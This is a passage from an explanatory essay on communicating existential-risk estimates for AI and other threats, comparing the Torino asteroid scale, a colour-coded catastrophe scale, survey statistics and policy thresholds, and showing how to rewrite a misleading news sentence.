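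Whatever format the writer chooses, the number should be no more exact than the evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey gave an estimate of 19% for human extinction this century, which *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) uses as an example of meaningless precision. The figure suggests that the respondents could tell 19% from 20%, when "about 1 in 5" would have been enough.

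None of this helps if readers don't know what event the number refers to. Budescu and colleagues give the example of an IPCC statement that a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current is very unlikely. Two people could agree on the meaning of "very unlikely" but disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. "Catastrophe" and "doom" are ambiguous in the same way in statements about AI.

### Scales for asteroids and for everything else

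Astronomers use the Torino scale, developed by the planetary scientist Richard Binzel, to tell the public about the danger from asteroids. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* explains that an object's level, from 0 to 10, depends on its chance of hitting the Earth and the energy of the impact. According to NASA's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, level 0 means that a collision is effectively impossible or the object is too small to do much harm, while level 10 means that a collision is certain and could threaten the future of civilisation.

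NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) both use the scale. In early 2025 they were tracking asteroid 2024 YR4, which was about 50 metres wide and might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* put the chance at up to 2.8% on 18 February. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1%, which Live Science's *'That's Zero Folks!'* describes as the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The asteroid reached level 3, but within days new observations ruled out almost all the orbits that would have hit the Earth, and it dropped to level 0. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gave a final chance of 0.004%.

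A probability often rises like this before it falls to zero. Suppose astronomers start with 100 equally likely orbits, one of which hits the Earth, giving a 1% chance of impact. If new observations rule out 70 of the harmless orbits, the chance rises to 1 in 30, or 3.3%. If the next observations rule out the dangerous orbit, it falls to zero. The 3.3% estimate was correct given the earlier observations, but most asteroids that reach that point will still miss. Binzel told Rayl (2005) that if an object has a 1 in 50 chance of hitting the Earth, the danger will very probably go away once astronomers have enough data. When astronomers reworded the scale that year, they suggested that an object at level 4 deserved public attention only if the encounter was less than ten years away.

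The scale works because astronomers can calculate the orbit and the impact energy, and because they will soon know more. A 3% estimate for extinction from AI is the same number as the estimate for 2024 YR4, but no observation will confirm it or rule it out within a week.

Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a similar scale for all global catastrophic and existential risks. Its six colours depend mostly on the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years. Each colour has a matching level of response, which they took from earlier work by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

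| Colour | Chance of extinction over 100 years | Matching response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A larger Cuban missile crisis |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict regulation | AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Nuclear war, synthetic biology |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Global warming, supervolcanoes |
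| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor incentives | Asteroids |
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |

Most of the colours cover a factor of 100, which suits such uncertain estimates. They also give people a common reference, such as "at the same level as asteroids". But Ord's two estimates fall exactly on boundaries, with his 10% for AI between orange and red and his 0.1% for climate change between yellow and orange. Small changes in these estimates could therefore put the two risks in the same colour or two colours apart. The tournament's medians for AI, 0.38% and 3%, are both orange.

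The colours also don't show that the outcomes differ. In a more detailed table, Turchin and Denkenberger give AI a 1–10% chance of destroying all life on Earth if nobody tries to prevent it, and global warming a 0.1–1% chance of killing more than a billion people. They suggest that any global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction, which would make the extinction risk from warming at least 0.001–0.01%. On that assumption, AI is up to about a thousand times as likely as warming to cause extinction, whereas comparing the table's percentages directly would give a ratio of ten.

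Turchin and Denkenberger would allow experts to rate AI red even if they cannot estimate its probability. This makes the scale easier to use but more misleading, because readers who know that red means 10–100% will assume that somebody estimated the probability. Unlike the Torino scale, their proposal doesn't seem to have come into official use. The best-known public measure of several global risks is still the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which expresses danger as time left before midnight. Midnight has no stated probability, so readers cannot use the clock to compare two risks.

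### "Half of AI researchers"

One of the most popular statistics about AI risk is that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. It comes from the AI Impacts surveys, and nearly every part of it needs correcting.

The general question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. Someone could therefore answer 50% without expecting anybody to die, if they thought machines might take permanent control of humanity.

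"Half" fits the December 2024 survey, where the share was 51%, but not the general question in 2023, whose median answer was 5%.

AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies from the latest survey, so the 51% who gave an answer of 10% or more are at most about 800 people. Because only about one in ten of the researchers it invited took part, roughly 4% of those invited are known to have given such an answer, and the views of most of the others are unknown.

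A fair version would be: "In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, 51% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. About one in ten of those invited took part." This is longer than the original, but it lets a reader judge how reliable the figure is. If there is no room for both sentences, "half of the AI researchers who answered one survey" is still much better than "half of AI researchers".

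### Comparison without numbers

People can also compare AI with other risks by naming them together. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

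The statement refers to extinction only in connection with AI. It calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", which could mean something much milder, and it is about priority rather than probability. It therefore doesn't imply that the signatories thought AI was about as likely as nuclear war to end humanity, though many readers will conclude that they did. The absence of climate change also doesn't imply that they thought it less serious, since "such as" introduces examples.

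This kind of comparison can be very loose. Someone who agreed with Ord that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war could sign the statement, and so could someone who thought nuclear war was more dangerous.

This vagueness let people with very different estimates agree in public on something they all believed, and it avoided false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt", because it doesn't present the signatories' fears as a calculation. A short list of dangers can show that a group takes AI seriously, but finding out how much more seriously its members take AI than nuclear war requires asking each of them for a number.

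### Whether the numbers can justify policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of existential risk, though not to forecasting as research or to companies using the forecasts. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans the public release of powerful AI models because forecasters put the risk of extinction at 10%. It has to explain the decision to the companies and researchers who lose out, and the explanation can only come from the forecasters. If they can offer only their judgement, the government has no proper justification for the ban.

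Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about officials putting the number into a cost-benefit calculation. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, which could justify almost any restriction. If the calculation includes everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny probability outweighs all other concerns. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They think experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

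The obvious reply is that leaving out the number does not remove the judgement behind it. Suppose a proposed restriction would delay new medicines and cost a million lives, but would halve the chance that AI kills everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it would save lives on balance if the chance of extinction were above

1 million / (8 billion × 0.5) = 0.025%,

or 1 in 4,000. An official who rejects the restriction in order to save lives must think that the risk is lower than that, or that the restriction would not work as well as promised. The official can avoid saying so, but the decision depends on it all the same.

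Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about how likely a catastrophe would be with and without the restriction. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader of the essay asked whether governments should also make sure their policies would help if the risk were high. That seems a fair addition, and governments wouldn't need a precise probability to choose a policy that passes both tests.

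For other policies, publishing the threshold as well as the estimate can help. In the example, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both well above the 0.025% threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The 0.015% that Narayanan and Kapoor associate with techno-optimism is below the threshold and would change the decision. Stating the threshold also draws attention to the claim that the restriction would halve the risk, which may be harder to defend than any of the forecasts.

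Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability alone is not enough. They cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, which explains why two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for policy. One may rest on sound evidence and leave little room for reasonable disagreement, while the other does neither. An official could act on the astronomers' 3% estimate for 2024 YR4 without defending anybody's intuition, but one who acts on a 3% estimate for AI should publish the reasoning behind it and expect people to dispute it.

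### Why the likelier risk may not come first

A risk's priority depends on more than its probability. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of the Sun, which will almost certainly become a red giant and destroy life on Earth, but not for billions of years, so nobody should spend money on it now. They add that the exact probability often makes little difference to what people should do. Governments should prepare to deflect a large asteroid in much the same way whether its chance of hitting the Earth is 5% or 25%.

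The value of spending on a risk depends on how much an extra dollar reduces it. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 3% from AI and 0.1% from climate change, and another billion dollars could cut either the AI risk by a thousandth (0.003 percentage points) or the climate risk by a twentieth (0.005 points). The money would then do more good spent on climate change, even though the AI risk is 30 times as large. These figures are invented, and the real ones could easily favour AI. Governments and companies already spend far more on climate change, so the best opportunities there may have been taken, whereas relatively few people work on preventing an AI catastrophe. On the other hand, those people may not know how to spend another billion dollars well.

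When prevention has to start also matters. Extreme warming would probably arrive late in the century, but preventing it requires cutting emissions long before then. Someone who ranks risks by when the disaster would happen will start too late on those that need the most preparation.

Ord's policy recommendations do not follow the order of his risk estimates. He put the combined risk from nanotechnology, dystopian societies and a few other man-made dangers at 1 in 50, which is 20 times his figure for nuclear war. Yet *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that his recommendations include items on nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage but none specifically about those other dangers. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because governments know how to negotiate an arms control treaty, but it is much less clear what they should do about a possible future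 dystopia.

An estimate of existential risk leaves out lesser harms, which also matter. Cutting emissions would save people from heat, floods and failed harvests even if climate change had no chance of ending civilisation, and for many people these are the main reasons to act. Work on AI safety may also prevent fraud, accidents and cyberattacks. A writer who reports only the existential risks should therefore avoid suggesting that those risks settle which problem deserves more attention.

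### Rewriting a poor sentence

Suppose a journalist writes, "Experts say AI is a hundred times more likely than climate change to wipe us out, so we should stop worrying about the climate."

The conclusion has to go first. Even if AI were a hundred times as dangerous as climate change, climate change would still do a great deal of harm, and work to reduce it might still be good value.

"Experts say" should go too, because the hundredfold figure comes from one person's book. The sentence could instead read, "In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI was a hundred times more likely than climate change to wipe us out."

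That still gets the outcome wrong, because Ord was not estimating the chance that everyone dies. His figures also covered only the next hundred years. A sentence that corrects both would be: "In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI was a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential."

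The sentence is now accurate, but "a hundred times" gives no idea how large either risk is. It would be equally true of 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. The journalist should replace the ratio with the two estimates, using the same denominator, and then say how uncertain they are:

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He put the chance over the next hundred years at about 100 in 1,000 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. These were personal judgements, which he thought could easily be three times too high or too low. Other researchers have given much lower figures for both.

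A headline is too short to include all of this, but it can name the source and leave out the multiple: "Oxford philosopher rates AI a bigger threat than climate change to humanity's long-term future."
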